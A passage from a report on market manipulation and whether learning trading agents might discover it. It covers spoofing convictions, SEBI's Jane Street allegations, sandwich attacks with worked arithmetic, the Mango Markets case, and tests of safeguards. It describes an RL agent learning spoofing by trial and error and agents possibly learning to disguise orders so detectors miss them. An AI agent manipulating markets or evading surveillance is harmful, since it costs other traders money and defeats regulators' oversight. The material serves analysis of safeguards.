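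- Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, used records of individual trades to identify the brokers handling large forced sales. Those brokers' other clients were more likely to sell alongside the distressed fund than to buy from it. They earned about 0.25% over ten days, and the fund's selling costs rose by 40%.

The second result is stronger evidence of harm because it includes the cost to the victim. It also suggests that the predators' advantage came partly from information leaked by brokers, which a program using only public prices would lack.

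Traders do not always exploit a sale they can predict. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016), in *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, studied a large oil fund that had to replace its expiring futures every month on publicly known dates. On those days, more accounts supplied liquidity, spreads were narrower and the order book was deeper. The oil futures market is large, so many traders who knew the dates could compete for the fund's business. A distressed fund is much easier to exploit when only a few clients of one broker know about its troubles.

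These studies show that selling early can be profitable and can deepen a fall in prices, but not that funds caused distress in order to profit from it. Most of the trading took place over days or months, and the data do not separate decisions made by people from those made by programs.

### Spoofing in Korea

The best early measurement of spoofing comes from *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013), which used complete Korea Exchange records of orders and trades that identified individual accounts. At the time, the exchange published the total quantity waiting on each side of the book, but showed prices only for the orders closest to the market. A trader could therefore create the appearance of strong demand by placing a huge buy order so far below the current price that it would almost certainly never trade.

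The researchers counted an order as spoofing if it was at least twice the previous day's average order size and at least six price steps from the market, and the trader then placed an order on the opposite side and withdrew the first one. Traders who did this made substantial profits. They concentrated on small, volatile companies with low share prices and less transparent management.

Because the definition relies on a pattern, it may include a few traders who honestly changed their minds, and it would miss spoofers who placed their false orders nearer the market. But the result confirms that false orders can make money, which Cartea and colleagues could only suggest from their Nasdaq probabilities. The weakness depended on a display rule that the exchange could change. In a modern market, a spoofer would have to place its orders where other traders can see them.

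*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020), a theoretical study, identifies two sources of profit for a trader who spoofs while selling a holding. The trader needs fewer costly market orders, and the price drifts upward while the order book looks buy-heavy. A large enough fine stops the spoofing, as in the grid model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues.

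### Coscia and Sarao

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, hired a programmer in 2011 to automate the strategy. His programs placed a small order that he wanted to trade and large orders on the other side of the market that he did not want to trade. They cancelled the large orders if the small order filled, if part of a large order traded, or after a fraction of a second. They then repeated the process with the sides reversed to close the position. *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation* (Wang, 2023) reproduces an example from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which a purchase and a sale took place within about 600 milliseconds.

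Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, the first conviction under the US anti-spoofing law, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The programmer's testimony that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy" was clearer evidence of the program's purpose than the orders themselves.

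Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house. His program placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they stayed visible but rarely traded. According to American prosecutors, on the day of the Flash Crash these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the sell side of the visible order book. The program changed them more than 19,000 times. Sarao earned about $879,000 that day.

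Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his role in the crash is much less certain. He switched off his program at about 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, reconstructed the day from detailed order data and judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They considered the large selling program sufficient to explain it, given an already unsettled market. A manipulator's presence during a crisis is poor evidence that manipulation caused it, though Sarao's false sell orders may still have weakened the market a little.

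Large firms have also faced spoofing cases. Kansal (2025) notes in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* that the American firm Tower Research Capital paid $67 million in 2019. In the Coscia and Sarao cases, a person chose the strategy, and programs then carried it out quickly and repeatedly.

### The allegations against Jane Street

A much larger case in India's stock market is still unresolved. In an interim order on 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused four companies belonging to Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating share indices to profit from options (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025).

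Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option on the index gains value when it rises, and a put option gains when it falls. These options settle on share prices from a much thinner market. On 17 January 2024, the day SEBI analysed in most detail, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly each option responds to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares.

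The index had opened 3% lower that morning after disappointing results from one bank. SEBI describes what followed as two phases:

| | 9:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth |
| Bank Nifty options | Bought puts and sold calls, a bet on a fall as large as 321 billion rupees of shares | Closed some of the bet and let the rest expire |

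In SEBI's account, the morning purchases held the index up, which made puts cheap and calls expensive while Jane Street was buying puts and selling calls. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down before the options expired. Jane Street lost 616 million rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.35 billion on the options. The options position was so large that the index had to fall by only about 0.2% to cover the loss.

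SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. On three others, it alleges a simpler strategy that it calls "extended marking the close", which means trading heavily near the end of the day to move the average price at which options settle. Over the 18 days, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the related shares and futures. SEBI also alleges that the firm manipulated another index, the Nifty, on three days in May 2025, after the exchange had warned it in February to stop such trading.

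SEBI found the 18 days by starting with those on which Jane Street had earned the most from Bank Nifty options, so large profits on those days are expected and don't show that the firm's own trades moved the index enough to earn them. The 18 days account for about a tenth of the 433 billion rupees the firm made on all index options over the 27 months SEBI examined. SEBI had not yet investigated the other days.

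### How well the trading data support the allegations

To measure pressure on prices, SEBI took the price of each Jane Street trade, subtracted the price of the trade just before it, and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares on the morning of 17 January, the total was +1,653 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659 for everyone else. The share cost only about 990 rupees and fell by 6.45 rupees.

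The totals are large because the measure counts the same small movement repeatedly. Suppose one trader keeps buying at 100.10 and others keep selling at 100.00. Each purchase adds 0.10 to the buyer's total and each sale takes 0.10 from the others', even though the price has no net change. The measure is good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, at the price sellers were asking, but it does not show where the index would have been without those purchases, which one would need to know to calculate the effect of the alleged manipulation.

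SEBI's figures for 10 July 2024, one of the days of alleged closing manipulation, also do not clearly support its description of a sharp decline in the index over the final 45 to 60 minutes. Jane Street sold about 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures in the last hour, while holding options that would gain from a fall. But in SEBI's table, Bank Nifty futures rose slightly, from 52,282.95 at the start of the firm's selling to 52,311.50 at the end. Futures on eight of the 11 banks listed also rose. The sales may have kept prices from rising further, but prices alone cannot prove it.

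Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in 2024 that the trades were meant to manage its "delta", the amount its whole position gains or loses when the index moves. It has since called them conventional index arbitrage, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. In index arbitrage, a trader buys shares when they are cheap compared with the options, sells the equivalent in options, and earns the difference when the two prices meet. Selling the shares as the options expire is a normal part of the strategy.

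The morning trades fit that explanation in direction but poorly in size. Buying shares offsets part of a bet on a fall, but the shares and futures covered only about 14% of the options exposure that SEBI calculated. Selling them in the afternoon removed even that protection while the bet was still open. To explain the difference, Jane Street would need to show that it had other positions or another purpose.

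The firm has stronger arguments about the evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that its lawyer told the tribunal the index shares had risen when Jane Street sold. That is consistent with the July figures. Mint's *Jane Street seeks trading data from Sebi in market manipulation case* reports that two reviews in 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, found no evidence that the trades had influenced the index to benefit Jane Street's options. The exchange's review covered 16 of the 27 months, and SEBI's covered 17.

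Jane Street also wants to know who was on the other side of its trades and when they placed their orders. Its lawyer argued that if a large number of sell orders were already waiting, accepting them was not necessarily an aggressive attempt to raise the price. SEBI replies that it has supplied everything it relied on and that the counterparties are irrelevant because it does not accuse them of collusion. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* also reports the firm's complaint that SEBI never defined a "large" position and chose, after the fact, the time periods it used to identify manipulation of the close.

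The case has not reached a final decision on manipulation. Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million) that SEBI calls unlawful gains, and SEBI lifted the trading ban, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. SEBI's lawyer said the order would probably be withdrawn if the firm convinced the regulator that it had not manipulated the market. On 21 October, the Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its decision on whether Jane Street should get more documents (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

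### No public case of a learned manipulator

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court had publicly found that a learned policy manipulated a market without anyone intending it. In its Jane Street order, SEBI says the firm's trading systems were "clearly designed" to reverse the morning's trades and does not allege that an agent learned to do so.

SEBI inferred from repetition over 15 days that the trading pattern was designed, but the repetition would look the same if training had produced the strategy. Like the simulated benchmark manipulators, an agent whose reward included profits from the options could learn to accept a small loss on shares every expiry day. Nothing public suggests that this happened here, but a regulator could see the whole strategy and still not know whether a person or a training process had found it.

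The real cases make part of the fear more credible because they show that actual markets have weaknesses an agent could profit from. Traders have earned money from false orders and from other people's forced sales, and SEBI alleges that one firm earned far more by moving an index. But most of these cases involve people who already understood the weakness and could tell a programmer what to build. An agent would have to find it through trial and error, with limited data and under its firm's risk controls. Court cases are also a poor guide to average profits because they leave out traders who tried the same thing and lost money or escaped notice.

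### Why order data may not reveal one

Learned manipulation could be harder to recognise than Coscia's. His large orders almost never traded, so the difference between fill rates of 36% and 0.08% stood out. In the model by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, an agent was sometimes better off when its large order filled. Such an agent would have less reason to avoid fills, and its orders might look more like those of an ordinary market maker.

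Ideally, a detection program would train on orders from proven manipulators and honest traders, but Wang points out that real markets provide too few labelled examples. She therefore simulated a spoofer and trained a second program to make the spoofer's orders resemble market making. The altered orders were smaller, covered a wider range of prices and stayed balanced between buying and selling, but they moved prices less and were more likely to trade by accident. A trading agent could in principle learn a similar disguise if its training penalized it for triggering alarms.

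The profit from manipulation may be made in a different market from the suspicious orders. Jane Street's trades in bank shares, viewed alone, lost money. An Indian company in the group bought and sold the shares within the day, while a legally separate Singapore company made most of the group's profit on index options. SEBI had to combine the accounts and compare three kinds of market to see the alleged strategy. It began looking only after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees' new firm of using its secret Indian strategy. A strategy learned by a trading agent may not come to light this way, because there may be no employees who know it well enough to take it to another firm.

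Since order records don't show how a firm's program chose its orders, some past investigations may have involved a learned policy without anyone noticing.

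## Automated profit-taking in cryptocurrency markets

Automated traders are easier to study on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can download every trade and see which account made it. Many exchanges there are programs on the blockchain, so their pricing rules are public code. A trader can also bundle several trades into one transaction that either completes in full or has no effect. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a bundle often makes a bot's intention explicit. For example, a transaction that buys a token for 2 ether and sells it for 3 is clearly meant to profit from the price difference.

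The ledger shows a bot's trades but not its owner's name. It also doesn't show whether a person wrote the bot's strategy or the bot learned it, because the software that chooses the trades usually runs on the owner's computer.

### Trading ahead of pending orders

On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, transactions traditionally wait in public view until a block producer collects them into the next block and chooses their order. Traders can pay a higher fee to go first. Daian and colleagues found bots that watched the waiting transactions and outbid each other on fees to trade ahead of them. In one contest between two bots, the highest bid rose by 15% in 1.7 seconds.

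Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing, adding or leaving out transactions. Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had taken at least $6 million from one simple type of MEV, bundles of trades that gain in every asset traded. One such gain probably came from a typing error in which someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. The researchers also warned that a large enough profit could lead block producers to rewrite past blocks to capture it, which would make the ledger less reliable.

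In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a customer's purchase and sells just after it. The arithmetic is exact in a constant-product pool, the most common form of the automated pools that Aldridge modelled. The formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant, so a buyer receives

Coins received = coins in pool × dollars paid / (dollars in pool + dollars paid)

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and $100,000, and a customer wants to spend $10,000. Undisturbed, the customer would get 90.9 coins. A bot gets in first:

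| Trade | Coins in pool afterwards | Dollars in pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bot pays $5,000 for 47.6 coins | 952.4 | $105,000 |
| Customer pays $10,000 for 82.8 coins | 869.6 | $115,000 |
| Bot sells 47.6 coins for $5,971 | 917.2 | $109,029 |

The bot earns $971 and the customer gets 8.1 fewer coins. A 0.3% fee on each trade would lower the profit to about $933.

If the customer had not traded, the bot would have sold its coins for exactly the $5,000 it paid, before fees. No round trip in this pool can profit from its own price impact alone, so the pool lacks the weakness that Huberman and Stanzl described. The bot's profit depends on knowing about someone else's order, which makes the strategy closer to predatory trading.

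Customers can limit their losses by setting a worst acceptable price. If this customer accepted at most 1% fewer coins than expected, the bot could spend only about $528 beforehand and would earn about $110. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a report by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, notes that buyers of meme coins typically set loose limits, which makes them attractive targets.

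A sandwich bot doesn't need RL because it can calculate the most profitable trade directly from the pool's reserves, the pricing formula and the customer's order. The popularity of sandwich attacks shows that traders exploit this weakness when they can, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a learning agent would discover the weakness.

### How much the bots earn

In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of trades, ending in June 2026, for sandwich attacks on orders that had some protection against them. They kept only bots with at least 100 sandwiches, most of them profitable, so that ordinary two-way trading would not inflate the count.

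| Blockchain | Sandwiches | Bots | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The average profit on Solana was only about $12, so the total depends on volume. The seven Ethereum bots seem to belong to one operator, judging by their code and deployment.

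Publicly visible orders were much easier targets. Heimbach and colleagues counted another 1.79 million sandwich attacks around public orders on Ethereum, and one bot made more than half of them. Before fees, 98.9% of these attacks were profitable, compared with 91.9% of those on protected orders.

As traders adapted, the share of Ethereum trades they sent publicly fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026, and sandwich attacks on public trades became much rarer. Attacks on protected orders replaced only a small part of the public ones.

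These estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on privately sent Ethereum orders in November and December 2024, which earned the attackers $293,786 and cost the victims $409,237. That profit is almost half of the $622,358 before fees that Heimbach and colleagues found over three years. Their stricter filter may explain part of the difference.

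Sandwiching is only one part of MEV. ESMA cites an estimate that Ethereum's block producers received about $1.1 billion between September 2022 and June 2024, equal to 0.12% of trading on the blockchain's exchanges. The figure includes ordinary fees and leaves out what the bots kept. Arbitrage, in which a bot buys a coin where it is cheap and sells it where it is more expensive, brought in revenue of $20.2 million a month, compared with $16.8 million for sandwiching.

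Bots also trade between these pools and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges, which keep private records. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 traders extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million such trades, with the top three taking about three-quarters of the total. This trading brings prices in the pools and on the exchanges closer together, whereas a sandwich only gives the customer a worse price.

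ESMA also found that MEV revenue jumps during market stress. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 and a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar lost its peg, revenue rose 8,000% above the month's baseline in three days. In the sell-off of August 2024 it rose by 700%. These bots therefore meet the first of the five conditions, that they profit from stress. But the figures don't show that any bot started or deepened a crisis. Arbitrage becomes more profitable when prices in different places diverge, and the bots may have helped bring them back together.

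### Pushing the price that a lender uses

Blockchain lending platforms automatically value a borrower's collateral at a market price. If that price comes from a thinly traded market, a borrower may be able to raise it and take out a larger loan.

Suppose a trader owns a million tokens that normally cost $0.10 each, and a platform lends up to half of their market value. The trader loses $150,000 on trades that push the price to $1. The tokens now appear to be worth $1 million, so the trader borrows $500,000 against them. When the price falls back, the trader keeps the loan and abandons the tokens, which are worth $100,000. The trader gains $250,000, and the lenders lose $400,000.

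This plan exploits the same weakness as benchmark manipulation. A learning agent might find it more easily than a plan that triggers forced sales. If the agent's reward values holdings at the market price, pushing the price appears profitable immediately, long before the agent borrows anything.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used this kind of weakness to take about $110 million from the platform Mango Markets. He inflated the price of its token, MNGO, and borrowed against the resulting gain. He called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department described the case as its first involving open-market cryptocurrency manipulation.

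Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025, for different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that Eisenberg's essential conduct did not include an investor's failed withdrawal in New York State or the work of a vendor's Manhattan staff who had helped identify the manipulation. Prosecutors then had to decide whether to retry those two charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

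The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the judge saw no false statement. The platform had measured the collateral's price itself and had no terms of service that required repayment. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, arguing that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide set conditions for borrowers, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

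The acquittal does not mean that a trader may do whatever the code allows. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed the trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software permitted.

On 16 November 2026, another judge of the same court, Jessica Clarke, relied on the ruling when she acquitted two brothers accused of taking about $25 million in cryptocurrency by luring sandwich bots into losing trades. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she also found no false statement. The case shows that a bot that follows a predictable rule to exploit others can become a target.

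### The cascade of 10 October 2025

On the evening of Friday 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Cryptocurrency prices fell steeply, and exchanges began closing the positions of traders whose collateral had run short. Weiss (2025), in *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*, calls it the worst liquidation event in cryptocurrency history. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* puts the total at $19.3 billion across at least 1.6 million accounts. Liquidation totals normally count the full size of closed positions, including the borrowed part, so traders' own losses on them would have been smaller.

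If each forced sale triggers r more on average, and r is below 1, one initial sale leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) sales in total. That total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) reports branching with r below 1, which eventually dies out without new outside pressure. The study dates the start of the October cascade to 20:50 UTC and classes it as the result of an outside shock. That label is not very reliable, because the same method classed an April 2025 cascade as internally driven even though it also followed tariff news.

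Some traders who had correctly bet on a fall also lost their positions. When liquidations exhaust an exchange's insurance fund, the exchange can close profitable positions on the other side, a practice called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes its use on 10 and 11 October as the largest so far. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that one exchange, Hyperliquid, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October. Auto-deleveraging makes causing a crash less attractive, because the exchange may close a winning bet before the price reaches its lowest point.

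The most disputed part concerns USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, which traders on the exchange Binance used as collateral. CoinGecko reports that it fell to $0.65 there, while The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* says it stayed near $1 in blockchain pools. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* roughly estimates that sales of $60 million to $90 million of USDe forced $500 million to $1 billion of liquidations on Binance. If those figures are right, someone with a large enough bet on a fall could have profited by selling USDe cheaply.

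Nobody has established that anyone did. The public claims are these:

- Traders allegedly opened bets against bitcoin and ether on Hyperliquid minutes before Trump's post and made $192 million. If true, this would show that they profited from the crash, and perhaps that they knew of the announcement, but not that they deepened the fall.
- Some people allege a coordinated attack on Binance. ForkLog reports that analysts dismiss this, and that one of them places the fall in USDe after the wider price collapse. Binance also denies that USDe caused the crash, although it reported paying $283 million in compensation.
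- One commentator quoted by The Defiant said that market makers could not move their holdings because Binance's systems were failing. Their absence would then have been a technical problem, with no strategy behind it.

Better data might settle some of this, but much of the trading took place on conventional exchanges, which don't record trades on a public ledger. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has stopped publishing its detailed record of individual liquidations. Researchers can see prices and the total size of open positions, but they have to infer when the liquidations happened.

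### Whether any of these traders use RL

None of the bots in these measurements is publicly known to use RL. The clearest evidence of commercial interest in RL comes from *The Bidding Games* (Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who work for the trading firm MEV-X. The paper describes an agent trained to bid in auctions on the Polygon blockchain for the right to trade immediately after an order that has opened a price gap.

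Ordinary software finds the gap and calculates the trades. The agent chooses only what fraction of the expected profit to bid, without seeing the other bids. If a gap is worth $100 and the agent wins with a bid of 80%, it keeps $20. Its reward in training is the fraction it keeps, minus a penalty for losing. It learns by proximal policy optimisation, an RL method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

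Seoev and colleagues trained the agent on the first half of a record of 223,356 opportunities and tested it on the second half. One version received data on only the current opportunity, while the other also received data on five of the last ten auctions.

| Added to the historical auctions | Auctions won | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without history | 39.9% | 44.9% |
| Agent with history | 35.2% | 48.8% |

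The agent with history won less often but earned more because it overpaid less. In another test, it replaced the most successful real bidder and earned 43% more than that bidder had.

For the second result, the researchers could not see the next-highest bid in auctions that the real bidder had won, so they assumed that it was just below the winning bid. Under this assumption, the agent could not earn noticeably more than the bidder from those auctions, so its whole advantage must come from auctions that the bidder had lost. The agent also competed only against recorded bids. Seoev and colleagues acknowledge that real bidders would change their bids if a new competitor began taking their profits, and they report no live results.

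The experiment shows that RL can be useful where a formula cannot give the answer, in this case because rivals' bids are hidden. It is not evidence that an agent would learn to harm other traders, because this agent could only choose the size of its bid and so could not trade ahead of a customer or push a price.

Language models may be a quicker route to new strategies. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of language-model agents to write trading bots and improve them by testing them on past blocks. The system found five new variants of known strategies, which earned 1.02 to 15.97 times as much revenue as the originals, mostly because of better settings. The finished bots are ordinary programs that do not learn. The researchers gave the system sandwiching as one of the strategies to work on, so it did not invent that harmful strategy itself. But a firm could get an exploitative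 bot this way without training an RL agent, and a regulator who looked only for RL would miss it.

### How far the lessons carry to stocks and bonds

Sandwich attacks would work poorly on stock exchanges. A stock exchange normally processes orders at the same price in order of arrival, and a trader cannot pay to see someone else's order and go ahead of it. Brokers see their clients' orders, but trading ahead of them is generally illegal. A stock trader also can't make a purchase and a later sale conditional on each other, so the price may move against the trader between the two. On Ethereum, attackers with less information about protected orders failed more often and paid 59% of their gross profit in fees. Attacks on a stock exchange would probably be even riskier.

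Identifying traders also works differently in cryptocurrency and stock markets. Heimbach and colleagues had to compare program code to infer that seven bots probably had one operator. Stock exchanges know which member firm sent each order, and regulators can demand the client's name. Private researchers usually can't, so the public evidence on cryptocurrency is more complete even though its traders are anonymous.

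The law is also clearer in regulated markets. Judge Clarke contrasted the brothers' case with spoofing on exchanges whose rules forbid it, where an order the trader intends to cancel can amount to a false statement. Ethereum had no comparable rules binding the brothers.

The October cascade began at 4:50 p.m. New York time, after the regular stock market had closed for the weekend. Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock and have no shared system for pausing trading. American stock exchanges pause trading after large falls, which gives buyers time to arrive and borrowers time to find more collateral. But a pause does not remove the need to sell, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation it made the crash only somewhat shallower.

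The weakness behind the Mango case may carry over better to other markets, especially bonds. Many bonds trade rarely, so a few transactions can influence the price at which lenders value a large holding. But a bond lender usually knows the borrower, can question a sudden price rise and can sue for repayment, so keeping the borrowed money would be much harder. A trader who instead pushed a price down to force a leveraged holder to sell would not need to borrow from such a lender.

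## Safeguards that have been tested, and the law on intent

A firm can try to keep an agent from learning a harmful strategy, catch the strategy in tests, or limit the damage once the agent is trading. Byrd (2022) tested the first approach in *Learning Not to Spoof* by letting one agent learn to spoof and then training others with safeguards.

### Training an agent not to spoof

The simulated market has 1,010 ordinary traders. Five hundred make random offers around a private valuation, and another 500 buy when the price is below their own estimate of the asset's value and sell when it is above. The other ten are fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the order book, so a spoofer can mislead them. They keep using the order book no matter how much money they lose.

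Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a neural network to detect spoofing. The network gives each sequence of 20 consecutive actions by one trader a score between 0 and 1. Its only inputs are whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. It made 37 mistakes on about 522,000 sequences outside its training data. This result is less impressive than it looks because every example of spoofing came from versions of the same strategy.

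The trading agents used Q-learning. The unrestricted agent could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, sell its holding, cancel its waiting orders, replace them at a new price, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange. Byrd then tried three safeguards:

- A restricted agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing.
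- For an agent guided through its reward, the program multiplied the profit on a sale by 1 minus the detector score. At a score of 0.9, a $1,000 profit counted as $100.
- For an agent guided through its choices, the program scored each possible next action together with the agent's recent orders, and made high-scoring actions less likely.

| | Detector score | Agent's daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
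|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1,445,000 |
| Unrestricted agent | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |

The study gives one average for the order-book traders and a separate figure for the fastest one. The totals in the last column assume that the average covers only the other nine. Under this assumption, gains and losses across the market balance.

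Nobody told the unrestricted agent to spoof, and unlike the Q-tables of Cartea and colleagues, its Q-table did not start with a spoofing policy. This is probably the best public evidence that RL can find spoofing by trial and error. However, Byrd had supplied the large buy orders and the cancellations, and had checked that a hand-written policy could make money by combining them, so the agent only had to discover the combination.

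The restricted agent lost money on 5% of days, and its average loss on those days was $195. The guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent and a third as much as the unrestricted one. They avoided the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses. But the unrestricted agent's profit of $61,764 comes from the largest order size tested, 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, it earned $120,997, so a firm that could choose the order size would give up more than four-fifths of its profit by using a guided agent.

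### What the detector may have missed

The guided agents may still have misled the order-book traders, who continued to lose money. Compared with the hand-written spoofing policy, guiding the agent's choices cut the detector score by 95% but the traders' losses by only 47%. The traders lost about 55 times as much as they did with the restricted agent.

One innocent explanation is that a guided agent placed large buy orders that it was willing to fill, and the order-book traders misjudged the market anyway. But the agent may also have spoofed occasionally, or in a way that the detector did not recognise. The published averages are not enough to tell which happened. Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score and acknowledges that guidance can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises. A better test would also compare how much the traders whom the agent could mislead lose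 to it with how much they lose to an honest agent that uses the same kinds of order.

Separately, the printed formula for guiding choices can wrongly make an action more attractive when its detector score is high, because it multiplies the action's estimated value by 1 minus that score. At a score of 0.9, an action worth 5 falls to 0.5, but one worth −5 rises to −0.5. Subtracting a penalty from the estimated value would avoid this.

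Manipulators can also adapt to detectors. WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* reports that Michael Wellman, who worked on the spoofing and benchmark simulations, expects an "arms race" between manipulators and regulators.

### What fewer actions would cost a market maker

The restricted agent could not place waiting orders, so it could not have acted as a market maker. Suppose a firm let its market-making agent place waiting orders but not cancel them. The agent offers 500 shares at $100.02 when they are worth $100.01, hoping to earn $5. Good news then raises their value to $100.10. The agent cannot withdraw the offer, somebody accepts it, and the firm loses $40, as much as it earns on eight good sales. To protect itself, the firm would have to offer fewer shares or charge a wider spread, which would raise its customers' trading costs.

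A limit on the size of waiting orders would cost less. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, an honest market maker never uses the large order, so removing it would stop the spoofing at no cost. In Byrd's market, the unrestricted agent earned 80% less with orders of 750 shares than with orders of 1,500. But real market makers have honest uses for large orders, so the right limit would depend on the market.

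Restricting the action set does little to prevent strategies built from ordinary trades. Mizuta's program could only buy, sell or do nothing, much like the restricted agent, and it arrived at a pump-and-dump strategy.

### Keeping outside positions out of the reward

If an agent can move a benchmark, its designer can leave any contract tied to that benchmark out of the reward. As in the earlier benchmark example, the agent then has no reason to accept a loss to move the price. This argument rests on arithmetic, and it applies only to strategies that profit outside the market where the agent trades. Byrd's agent learned to spoof without any outside position.

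Separating the rewards also has a drawback. A firm that sells options often buys shares to offset its risk, and an agent rewarded only for profit on the shares has no reason to do this well. The firm could set the required shareholding by a fixed rule and let the agent choose only how to trade towards it. But if the firm trains many versions of the agent and keeps the one that coincides with the highest company-wide profit, that choice lets the options contract affect training again.

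### Limits outside the agent

Some limits work without anyone knowing what the agent has learned. EU rules known as RTS 6 require firms that trade by algorithm to block orders that exceed set limits on price, value or volume. Firms must also limit how many messages they send and how often a strategy repeats without a check. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that traders should not be able to override these blocks or avoid them by splitting up an order. The briefing is non-binding and drew on a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets.

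Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate controls on outgoing orders at all of them. Hard limits also kept Wang and Saxena's language-model traders from deepening an outside crash, which is some evidence that limits can contain a crisis.

Order limits mainly guard against mistakes, such as an extra zero, and a harmful strategy may consist entirely of normal-sized orders. A loss limit does nothing while the strategy is profitable, and an alarm based on volatility may miss the long runs of falling prices that Aldridge modelled. British rules require a kill switch, which withdraws all unexecuted orders at once, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. But somebody has to see a reason to use it, and high profits rarely seem like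 one. Firms might therefore set alarms for unusual profits during stress as well as for losses. When India's regulator looked for suspicious days in Jane Street's trading, it started with the most profitable ones.

### Testing agents together

Hall proposed testing trading agents together in simulated markets, with stress scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Stress tests usually check whether a firm would survive, and he wanted these to check also for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. The tests would have to continue after deployment, because an agent can forget what it has learned and other agents can influence what it learns next.

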